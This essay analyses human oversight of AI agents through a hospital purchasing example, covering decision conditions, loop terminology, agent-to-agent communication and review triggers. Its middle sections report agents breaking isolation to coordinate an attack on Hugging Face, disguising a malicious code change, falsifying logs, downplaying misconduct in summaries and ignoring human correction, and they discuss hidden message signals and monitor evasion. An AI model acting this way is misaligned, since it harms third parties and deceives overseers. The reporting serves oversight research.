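# Keeping human decisions over AI outputs: when to listen, act, defer or refuse

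## What it means for a person to have a decision to make

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of an AI system by at least one person, usually someone with the authority to influence what the system does or what follows from it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives roughly this definition. It rests on a simple picture in which a machine produces something, and a person looks at it and decides what happens next. That picture fitted older systems fairly well, such as a program that scored a loan application for a clerk to read. It fits less well now that many AI systems are agents, which take a series of actions with software tools towards a goal. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes how a model's output may now edit a code repository, schedule another agent or move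 a physical instrument. Another machine can act on an output before any person has seen it. Whether people can keep a real say over such outputs depends first on what it means to have a decision to make.

### Four responses to an output

An output is anything an AI system produces that a person or another machine can use. The European Union's AI Act lists "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as examples. Baum and Laux (2026) add in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the stakes are, if anything, higher when an output triggers an action.

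A person can listen to an AI output, act on it, defer to it or refuse it. They listen when they consider it as evidence without treating it as binding. They act on it when they carry out its recommendation because their own check supports it. They defer when they let the machine's judgement replace their own. They refuse when they reject the output, or stop or reverse the action that follows from it. If they also put their own decision in its place, they override the machine.

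Suppose a hospital has an AI purchasing agent that watches stock levels, asks suppliers' agents for quotes, negotiates price and delivery, and places orders. A purchasing officer is nominally in charge. The agent recommends buying 40,000 pairs of surgical gloves at 12% below the usual price.

A hospital buyer whose AI agent recommends a discounted order of gloves can act on the recommendation if she has the supplier's certificates and the framework contract to hand and both support the order. If the gloves are one of three hundred routine reorders that day, all from approved suppliers who accept returns, and the agent's record on such orders is better than hers, she does well to defer to it and spend her morning on other work. If surgeons have complained to her about the fit of this brand and the agent has no access to their complaints, she should listen to the recommendation, treating the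 discount as a good reason to buy and weighing it against the complaints. If a recall notice for the same gloves arrived an hour ago, she should refuse.

How well a hospital is supervised depends on whether the officer can change her response when the facts change. Refusing many orders doesn't in itself make supervision better than deferring often. Acting on an order and deferring to the agent also look the same from outside, because the gloves arrive either way, so a log of approvals can't show which she did.

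### A decision on paper and a decision in practice

The hospital's policy may state that the officer approves every order, but in practice she has a decision to make only at a decision point, a moment when what happens to the output can still be changed and she is able to change it. Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line for no reason. Zhu and Cai similarly warn that an available takeover button doesn't prove that a person has control.

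Six conditions make the officer's decision on paper a decision in practice. The easiest way to see them is to remove them from the glove order one at a time.

A person has a decision to make only if she has an occasion to make it before the action is taken. Suppose a supplier's agent offers a quote for gloves that lapses after ninety seconds, and the hospital's agent accepts it. The purchasing officer reads about the purchase in the evening summary. However much she knows about gloves, she had no chance to use that knowledge before the hospital was committed.

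**Information.** Now the agent waits for the officer's approval, and her screen shows an order number, a total and a button. It doesn't show that the agent got the discount by switching from sterile gloves to non-sterile ones. She can say yes or no, but she can't tell a good order from a bad one. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer may need to understand a system's inputs as well as its outputs. For the officer, those inputs would include the quotes the agent turned down.

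A person needs time and attention to make a decision, even when she has the complete file. If she has three hundred files to decide in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each, without a break. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe this as the ordinary situation of people who use agents, because the intermediate steps come faster than anyone can meaningfully review them and users also have their own work to do.

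A person also needs the competence to judge what she is deciding. Even with enough time and all the information, she may not know whether a change of sterilisation standard matters. Perhaps she trained in accounts, or knew once but has negotiated nothing herself since the agent arrived. She will then end up deferring, even if the form calls it a decision.

**Authority.** Suppose she spots the problem, but hospital rules let only the finance director reject an order that saves more than 10%. She can advise against the gloves, but she no longer has the authority to reject them.

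Finally, a person has a decision to make only if her choice affects what happens. Suppose she has the authority to reject an AI agent's order for gloves, and she presses "reject". But the agent has already sent the supplier a binding commitment, or it places the same order again through a different supplier's agent. The gloves still arrive, even though her refusal is in the log.

These conditions affect one another. A skilled officer needs less time, and a well-designed summary can make up for some missing expertise. But having plenty of one condition does little to make up for lacking another entirely. A week to study an order doesn't help if the rejection never reaches the supplier. People also seem to notice when they have no meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on the oversight of a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable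 and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. These results describe how people felt and don't show how well they would have decided.

### Effective oversight and meaningful control

Sterz and colleagues reach a shorter list by starting from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. A person oversees a system effectively, on their definition, if and only if the person has

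- causal power, the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world;
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation;
- self-control, the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through;
- fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due.

Causal power covers three of the officer's conditions: occasion, authority and effect. It helps to keep them apart because each needs a different repair. A pause in the software creates an occasion, a change of policy confers authority, and only engineering further downstream ensures that a rejection takes effect. Information falls under epistemic access. Attention falls under self-control, and the paper's example is a fleet of autonomous vehicles so dull to watch that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. In the paper's scheme,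 time pressure erodes epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power too. The paper deliberately leaves out competence, because competence simply makes a person more likely to gain and keep the others. For the hospital, it still seems better to list competence separately, since the officer's skill can decay while her screen, hours and job description stay the same.

Fitting intentions have no counterpart among the six. An officer who takes bribes from a glove manufacturer fully has a decision to make, and she makes it corruptly. Sterz and colleagues give the case of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides its high rankings of people of colour. Effective oversight therefore requires more than having a real decision to make. Their formula is "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions", because they hold that causal power, epistemic access and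 self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. If the officer lacked the information or the power, she wasn't responsible for the bad gloves, even though her name is on the order. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may not be able to stop a person with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good ones more likely.

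In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask instead when a whole system, people and machines together, is under human control. They take the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons and explain what it requires by adapting a theory of moral responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the mechanism include machines, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

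The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The test is counterfactual and comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system passes if it would have responded differently, and in the right way, had the facts been different. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies fails this test. Its results were good, but it relied on the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A purchasing agent could fail in the same way. It might choose dependable suppliers for years because they happen to answer quickly, and then choose an undependable one that answers quickly.

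Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them to account for its effects. Suppose the engineers who built the purchasing agent know that it can't read recall notices, but assume that the hospital checks for recalls. The officer knows that she answers for the orders, but believes the agent checks for recalls. Nobody meets the condition, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

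On this account, the agent might be under meaningful human control even if the officer had no decision point. The reasons it tracks may be those of designers or legislators, and control needn't be close to the action in time or space, so the account allows hospitals to settle most purchases in advance through rules. Control doesn't guarantee good results, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control. An agent that tracked the hospital's reasons would stop for the recall notice without the officer's help. Her decision point protects against an agent that doesn't track them, and how much protection it adds depends on how well anyone can verify the tracking beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that operators have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check feasible.

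### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers, soldiers and lawyers usually discuss these arrangements in terms of a loop. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, described three categories. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do so while an operator oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it can do so without human input. The terms also apply outside the military, where a system may need a person's approval before it proceeds, proceed while a person watches and can step in, or proceed alone.

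Baum and Laux replace the spatial image with a causal one. A person in the loop is a gate, without whose contribution the process yields no result. A person on the loop is a switch, who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. Baum and Laux therefore see a change in kind between "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the human has a limited time to veto". An older scale of automation levels puts the second just one step above the first, as if they differed only slightly in degree. While the officer is at lunch, a system that requires her approval orders no gloves, but one that gives her ten minutes to object orders them without her.

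One person can hold several of these positions. The officer might approve each order above €50,000 and monitor the smaller ones with the power to step in. She might also read the logs every Friday, which can change only future orders, and set spending limits before the agent starts. Baum and Laux also count setting limits in advance as being on the loop, and think it may still work where agents act too fast for anyone to correct them in the moment.

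Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop is a poor guide to how well they oversee a system. An officer who clicks "approve" three hundred times without thinking is in the loop but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better. Similarly, Human Rights Watch counted weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous when the supervision was very limited.

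The vocabulary is also inconsistent. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reserves "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI drives decisions and people intervene selectively, which is close to what others mean by "on the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would drop the metaphor for decision systems altogether. They argue that a robot's control loop takes in information from sensors and sends instructions back to motors, while a system that decides on loans or triage has no such return path, and that talk of a loop mostly makes it seem safe. This seems right as a complaint about marketing. The narrow causal sense is still useful, though, because it is worth asking of any system what happens if the person does nothing.

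### Why keep the decision with a person, and why not

The most common reason for leaving a decision to a person is that people catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents' mistakes can be harmful or irreversible, and that testing beforehand can't cover them all because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. Sterz and colleagues also report the hope that people are better at judging unusual cases and taking social norms into account.

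Other reasons for leaving a decision to a person would hold even if the machine rarely erred. One is legitimacy. Some critics of autonomous weapons hold that it is wrong to leave life and death to a machine, however advanced. Hardly anyone would object to a machine buying gloves on those grounds, but rationing a scarce drug in a hospital is closer to a life-and-death decision. Another reason is accountability. Human Rights Watch considered holding the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself responsible for an unlawful attack, and found every option unsatisfactory. A third is the interests of the people affected by the outcome. Zhu and Cai distinguish them from whoever delegates a task and whoever operates the system, and say that they need notice, a way to contest the result, and a remedy. Patients and ward nurses never delegated anything to the purchasing agent, but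 if an officer has a real decision to make, they at least have someone to complain to.

Against all this stands the view that a human veto can make outcomes worse. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 orders are wrong and that the officer's catch rate, the share of wrong orders she stops, is one half. Suppose she also refuses 5% of the good orders by mistake. She then stops 10 bad orders and blocks 49 good ones. In general, with a share *e* of wrong orders, a catch rate *c*, a rate *f* of mistaken refusals, and costs *L* for a wrong order that goes through and *K* for a good one that she blocks, the veto pays only if

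*e* × *c* × *L* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *K*.

Here a bad order must cost the hospital about five times as much as a blocked good one, before counting the officer's salary. If the agent improves until only 5 orders in 1,000 are wrong, and the officer's accuracy stays the same, the required ratio rises to about twenty. The worry also has empirical support. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations often bring in AI to improve on human experts, then appoint the same experts to supervise it.

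This arithmetic doesn't cover legitimacy or accountability. Ben Green, a critic of oversight policies whom Wilson and colleagues quote, objects on those grounds too, arguing that such policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". When the six conditions aren't met, an officer's approval lets the hospital put a name on the form but doesn't protect patients.

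## How communication between machines removes chances to decide

Before the hospital in the glove example had any agents, several people handled each order. A storekeeper counted the boxes and emailed the purchasing officer, who rang a supplier. The supplier's clerk then booked a lorry. None of them was responsible for supervising the others, but each read the number on the order and could have asked why the hospital wanted ten times as many gloves as last month. In machine-to-machine communication, automated systems pass messages, data and commitments to each other without a person relaying them. When people no longer relay the orders, they also lose the chance to read and question them.

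### One order through six agents

Suppose the hospital's stock agent calculates that the wards need 40,000 pairs of gloves. That is 800 boxes of fifty pairs, so it sends the purchasing agent the message "gloves: 800". The purchasing agent buys by the carton, so it takes the message to mean 800 cartons. Each carton holds ten boxes, which brings the order to 400,000 pairs. The purchasing agent collects quotes, accepts the best one and has the finance agent reserve the money. The supplier's sales agent then passes the order to a warehouse agent and books a lorry through a carrier's agent.

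A person could have stepped in at any of the five hand-offs, but it gets harder at the later ones. Correcting the stock agent's message means changing one word. Once the purchasing agent has accepted a quote, the hospital must ask the supplier to release it from a contract. Once the lorry has left, someone has to pay for it to turn round.

The evidence suggests that a later agent often won't catch the mistake. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, describe "cascading reliability failures", in which one agent accepts another's error as valid input and builds on it. They cite a test of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic, where a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. They also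 cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got an answer wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second agent that reads "gloves: 800" may therefore be less likely than a second clerk to catch the error.

Sometimes agents carry on even after a person steps in. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. An agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, while people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist.

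Long chains like the one in the glove example are still unusual. Reid and colleagues conclude from conversations with companies in mid-2026 that organisations have many agents but rarely connect them deliberately, and that customer-facing systems often have only one agent active at a time. Walmart's negotiating agents still deal with human suppliers, so they mostly show how close companies are to having agents negotiate with each other. But chains can also form without anyone planning them. Agents that work for different employees already interact through shared calendars and documents, and a company that built its service agent for human customers may find that a customer has sent an agent instead.

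### Speed

If each of the six agents takes ten seconds, the glove order is complete in a minute. If a person must approve each of the five hand-offs and takes two hours on average to respond, the order takes ten hours. By then, a rival hospital whose agent answers at once may have bought the gloves. The hospital that keeps its decision points loses discounts, so the need for speed can lead it to remove those points even when nobody there wants them gone.

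*Reckoning with AI Agents*, by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, reports that panellists at a 2025 symposium at Oxford described this as a trade-off. They said that a rigid human in the loop often defeats the purpose of using agents, because much of their usefulness comes from their autonomy. That is a fair objection to approving all five hand-offs, but a much weaker one to approving just one, which would add two hours to the order and could still catch the cartons.

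Speed matters even more when something has gone wrong. Reid and colleagues argue that companies designed their oversight for cases that reach a supervisor at a human pace, and that a failure can spread through a system of agents before any supervisor can intervene. An officer who first learns of the cartons from the evening summary can only argue about returning them.

### Volume

Among *n* agents, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs could communicate. Ten agents have 45 possible pairs and 100 agents have 4,950, which is 110 times as many. The formula counts possible channels and doesn't measure how much agents use them. The six agents in the glove order used five of their fifteen possible pairs. A hospital that lets messages travel only along fixed routes can keep the number of channels close to the number of agents, but if all the agents can write to a place that all the others can read, every pair can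 communicate.

This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and some went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI afterwards let in three outside researchers, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), they report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. Within a few hours of the first message, over 50 agents had joined and sent more than a thousand messages. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

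Reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each takes about 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour working days. The agents wrote them in about five days, so roughly fifteen people would have had to read full time to keep up, assuming their attention never declined. This estimate is low, because about 6,000 of the items were files, which take longer to read than messages. A large company could assign fifteen readers. The harder problem is that the agents had improvised the board, so nobody had planned for people to read it.

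The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned, which together were longer than the messages. Many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even if each transcript had been only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work, to read them all.

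It is harder to say how fast this kind of traffic is growing in general. Google said in 2025 that it was processing around 480 trillion tokens a month, about fifty times the 9.7 trillion of a year earlier. Simon and colleagues cite the figure as a sign of the change in scale. But it counts all the text that Google's models process, including ordinary conversations with people, so it is only a loose guide to how much agents send one another.

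### Messages that people cannot read

The agents on the July message board wrote in something close to English. One agent used a long string of capitals joined by underscores to ask another, by its pseudonym, for details of its research. The investigators found such entries hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. They first took "PHASEONE", a recurring term, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit, more than two weeks after they began. Someone watching the board live would not have had that much time to work it out.

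Reid and colleagues call it "somewhat fortuitous" that today's agents reason in language people can follow. Agents do so because developers trained the underlying models on human writing. Further training to succeed at tasks may move the models towards more efficient but less readable forms of expression. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. Reid and colleagues see a collective action problem, since keeping reasoning readable takes care from both model developers and the companies that build agents on their models. What a model writes on the way to an answer may not match the strategy it follows, but Reid and colleagues still count readable reasoning among the best tools available for understanding why an agent did something.

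Some research systems of 2025 and 2026 let agents communicate without text. A language model computes with long lists of numbers. To produce a word, it reduces its latest list to a single choice from its vocabulary, and an agent that receives the word has to turn it back into numbers. In these systems, the first agent sends its numbers directly, which can convey much more information. A choice among 100,000 words and word fragments carries at most about 17 bits, since log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6. A list of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, a common size for a smaller model, takes up 65,536 bits. Much of that may be redundant, but an agent that sends only words discards most of what it has computed.

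Even if the hospital stored all those numbers, the purchasing officer couldn't read them. She would need another program to translate them into words, and she couldn't check the translation against the original. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators reconstructed events largely by tracing written messages back to the agents that wrote and read them. If the agents had exchanged numbers instead, a similar inquiry would have had far less usable evidence.

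Messages that look readable can also carry a second meaning through word choice or the timing and size of a bid. Reid and colleagues suggest having a program paraphrase each message before it reaches the next agent, which blocks many but not all such signals. They also warn against training agents on the monitor's verdicts, since this rewards agents that evade the monitor. It is unclear how often agents already do any of this. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, in an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, mention reports that two AI systems spontaneously developed their own language, which people mostly couldn't understand. They don't identify the cases, so the reports are hard to assess. For now, the ordinary jargon of the message board seems to be the better-documented problem.

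### Work split between organisations

In the glove order, three of the six agents belong to the hospital, two to the supplier and one to the carrier. If the hospital owned all six, it could at least read all their logs. Reid and colleagues build their analysis around this difference, distinguishing systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments such as the public internet, where an agent may deal with agents that unknown parties are responsible for. With each move from one organisation's system towards an open environment, an organisation can see and control less of what happens to its agent's outputs.

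Agents from different organisations can use the same word to mean different things. A form with fixed fields would have forced the stock agent to state a unit, which might have prevented the hospital's mistake with the cartons. But Reid and colleagues point out that even on a shared form, a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" may mean one thing to the sender and another to the receiver. The order can look correct in both the hospital's log and the supplier's log, so only someone who can see both and knows what each side meant can spot the mistake.

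It also isn't obvious whom the officer should call. The company that trained the model, the company that built the purchasing agent and the hospital that uses it each control part of what the agent does. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call this the "many hands" problem and argue that agents widen the existing gaps in what each party knows about the others' work. Testing in advance doesn't close these gaps either. According to the SIPRI essay, no framework requires or enables AI laboratories to test what happens when their agents interact with those of other laboratories.

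Harm can occur even when every organisation has a careful person at a decision point. Suppose the agents of fifty hospitals respond to the same rumour of a glove shortage and each doubles its order. Every officer sees one sensible order and approves it, and together the orders empty the warehouses and create the shortage. Reid and colleagues describe this kind of failure as a gap in population-level monitoring. They conclude that organisations have to share monitoring to remedy it, because no single participant can see the whole pattern.

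### Commitments made before anyone is asked

Once an agent has agreed a deal with another organisation, its owner can't undo it alone. The supplier ships goods, sets stock aside or hires subcontractors. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The negotiation takes several days. Partway through, the person in charge realises that she meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in the company's system. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and it closes the deal for more than the new limit allows. She noticed in time, she had the authority, and she used it. Her refusal simply never reached the agent, and what remains is the marketplace's dispute process. (How software can make such limits bind is a separate technical matter.)

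A poor price is harder to recognise than an unwanted deal for servers, and several experiments have looked at what happens when agents bargain for people. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a week-long classified-ads market among 69 employees at its San Francisco office. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that each had a budget of $100. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude first interviewed the participants about what they wanted to sell, their asking prices and their preferred negotiating style, and each then got an agent with instructions based on the interview. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the office's chat software, and the participants later met to swap the goods. TechWyse's *Anthropic's Project Deal Ran AI Agents as Buyers and Sellers* reports that the agents didn't ask for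 approval before closing a deal.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and only one determined who actually got what. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that people with Opus closed about two more deals on average, and that Opus got $3.64 more for identical items. The Decoder says people with the weaker agent didn't realise they were at a disadvantage, while ForkLog says participants didn't always notice. ForkLog also reports that telling an agent to be friendly or to drive a hard bargain barely affected the outcome.

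It isn't surprising that people missed the difference. Anthropic could see that a bicycle had sold for less in one copy of the market than in another, but the seller saw only her own sale. To recognise a poor deal, she would have needed to know what a better agent would have got for the bicycle, and her own agent's message log doesn't contain that. The result about instructions is more troubling for anyone who hopes people can keep control by instructing agents in advance. However, that result concerns instructions about tone rather than firm price limits, and the participants were Anthropic employees trading small items with colleagues, so the numbers may not carry over to hospital contracts.

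Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) studies the same question without people. In this open-source simulation, agents for customers and agents for businesses search for each other, ask questions, negotiate and pay, with invented data on both sides. It measures how much the participants gain from such a market and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias. The simulation allows repeated, controlled trials that an office market can't match. But because its customers are synthetic, it can't show whether people would notice that they had got a bad deal.

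Agents can also bargain badly. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an office vending machine that Anthropic gave Claude to run. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts when employees asked. A later version, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. These failures were easy to see because a shop has records of its costs and sales. Most people whose agent buys them a used bicycle have no such records, so it is harder for them to tell whether the agent got a bad deal.

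### Whether logs and summaries restore understanding

One reply is that machines keep excellent records. A phone call between a storekeeper and a supplier left no trace, but agents' messages can stay on file for years, and another AI system can search and summarise them for whoever is in charge. On this view, the officer loses some chances to read messages as they are sent but gains a better overview. Reid and colleagues themselves recommend such tools for reviewers.

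The Hugging Face investigation is a very good test of this claim because the investigators were experts, OpenAI gave them the agents' unredacted reasoning, and they spent around $400,000 in computing credits on AI agents to analyse the data. The investigation succeeded in important respects. They established the order of events, identified the agent that coordinated much of the work, and estimated what share of the messages concerned the attack. They say that an investigation like this would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had without AI assistance, and the reading times above support this.

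Yet METR lists the same assistance among the investigation's main limitations. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but concluded that they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent" about what the machines had done.

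The summaries also tended to play down the agents' misconduct. During the attack, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up this episode didn't make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the matter, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR found no specific evidence that either analysis agent was lying. But both ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and the investigators say they couldn't have been confident of detecting a lie. The underlying records weren't fully reliable either, because agents had falsified some entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, although every case the investigators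 found was small and easy to spot.

An everyday summary can meet a lower standard than a forensic inquiry, but it still has to cover the right questions. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues explain that what a person needs to learn from an agent includes what it can do and is about to do, and afterwards whether it achieved the goal and caused side effects. The person also needs a way to verify this information at a manageable level of detail. An evening summary that reads "Gloves ordered: 800 units, 12% below usual price" accurately reports success, but the officer, who thinks in boxes, would approve of it without noticing that the order was in units.

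An organisation can measure how much its logs and summaries help reviewers. Reid and colleagues propose giving reviewers a sample of completed tasks and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened, then scoring their accuracy and timing them. But even a perfect score would only show that reviewers can understand a task after it is finished. The attack on Hugging Face was over by the middle of July, the outside investigators arrived on 29 July, and they published on 26 August. Their findings can change how OpenAI runs its next test. If a summary mentions the cartons and reaches the purchasing officer before her agent accepts the quote, she can still stop the order.

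## Choosing which outputs a person must see

Suppose the hospital's agents prepare 1,000 orders a day, and the purchasing officer needs six minutes to check one properly. Checking them all would take 100 hours. She works eight, so she can check at most 80, and the other 920 must go out unchecked. Somebody has to choose which orders she sees and when. Placement is when she looks: before the agent acts, while it works, after it has finished, or in a sample of finished orders. A trigger is a condition that sends a particular order to her.

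### Before, during or after the work

As with the cartons of gloves, a mistake is easiest to correct before the agent accepts a quote, but requiring the officer's approval then delays every order. If she watches while the agent collects quotes, no order has to wait, but she has only seconds to spot a problem before it becomes a contract. If she reviews orders afterwards, she has all the facts, but it is often too late to correct a mistake. Checking a random sample of finished orders lets her correct very few of them, but it helps her estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. If 2% of orders are wrong and she checks 50, her sample has a 64% chance of including at least one wrong order.

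Early checks seem to be common so far. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran at most ten steps before an intervention and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026) describes what such checks involve in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. The paper distinguishes auditing finished work, monitoring work as it happens, and steering, which means setting the agent's task, permissions and limits before it starts.

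One laboratory task shows why an audit has to cover more than the result. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range, and the team found the shortcut only when they retraced the agent's steps. But retracing takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. A person reading at 250 words a minute would need about half an hour to audit the answer, which was two city names.

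Monitoring adds time pressure to all that reading, so the lead researcher looked for one telling sign. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so a plot of the two leg tips should show two waves moving in opposite directions. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. A purchasing officer could plot each order against the usual monthly quantity, and the 800 cartons of gloves would stand out at once. But a plot can look right even when the data are wrong. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the waves still look normal.

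Steering avoids some of these problems, but the person has to foresee them. The officer could tell her agent that "800" means boxes only if she had already thought of the confusion. The laboratory team argued over how much of the method to put in an agent's instructions. An agent fills gaps in sparse instructions with its own assumptions, but writing very detailed instructions means the scientists do much of the work themselves.

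Passi and Singh conclude that people need knowledge, observation and control to intervene well, which overlap with the officer's six conditions. They say that builders tend to provide a way to intervene but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent did. Their cases come from a team whose job is to find agents' mistakes, so the cases show how checks fail but not how often they fail elsewhere. If anything, a busy purchasing officer would retrace fewer steps than the scientists did.

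### What sends a case to a person

Most triggers belong to one of six types, and each misses something.

| Trigger | An order it stops | An order it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed category | Any order for sterile goods | A dangerous order in a category that nobody listed |
| Value at stake | Any order above €10,000 | A €15,000 order that the agent splits in two |
| Irreversibility | Gloves that the supplier won't take back | Returnable gloves that arrive too late to replace |
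| Low machine confidence | The agent is only 60% sure that "800" means cartons | The same mistake, when the agent is 99% sure |
| Attempt to exceed permissions | The agent tries to pay from another department's budget | A bad order within its own budget |
| Request for help | The agent asks whether "800" means boxes or cartons | A problem that the agent doesn't recognise |

A program outside the agent can check an order's category, price, return terms and budget. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose writing such checkpoints into an application's specification and having a separate layer of software enforce them, so that they don't rely on the agent to limit its own actions. Reversibility can also determine how much authority the agent gets. Zhu and Cai describe a range from recommending actions, to taking reversible actions with approval, to acting directly.

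Low confidence and requests for help depend on the agent's own assessment. An agent can therefore flag an ambiguity that no rule covers, but it can also ask too often. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested agents on simulated customers who gave details only when asked. Agents with a limit on interruptions took up less of the customers' attention and achieved a better overall result than agents that could ask freely.

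Official guidance mostly combines these triggers. An international meeting on AI safety that Singapore organised in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and the tenth is human oversight. It calls for human decisions at defined points, on the grounds that people can't approve every action in a long chain. Those points should depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Oversight can take the form of advance approval, live monitoring, batch review or AI-assisted review. The triggers in Singapore's own model framework for agents are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set themselves. Neither document gives a figure for "high-stakes", so a hospital that follows them has to set its own.

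### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule is to send a case to a person when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*,

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *c* is the reviewer's catch rate, *L* is the loss if the error goes through, and *r* is the cost of the review. The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average.

Suppose 2% of orders are wrong, the officer catches half of the wrong ones, and a review costs €20, including her time and the delay. If a mistake would cost the hospital €50,000, reviewing the order saves 0.02 × 0.5 × €50,000 = €500 on average, so the agent should escalate it. If a mistake would cost €500, the review saves only €5 on average, so the agent should send the order without her review. The review breaks even when a mistake would cost €2,000.

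The loss can differ greatly from the price. A €50,000 order that the supplier will take back may lose only the return freight, while €300 of the wrong ventilator filters could injure a patient. Unlike the earlier veto formula, this rule does not count the good orders that the officer refuses by mistake.

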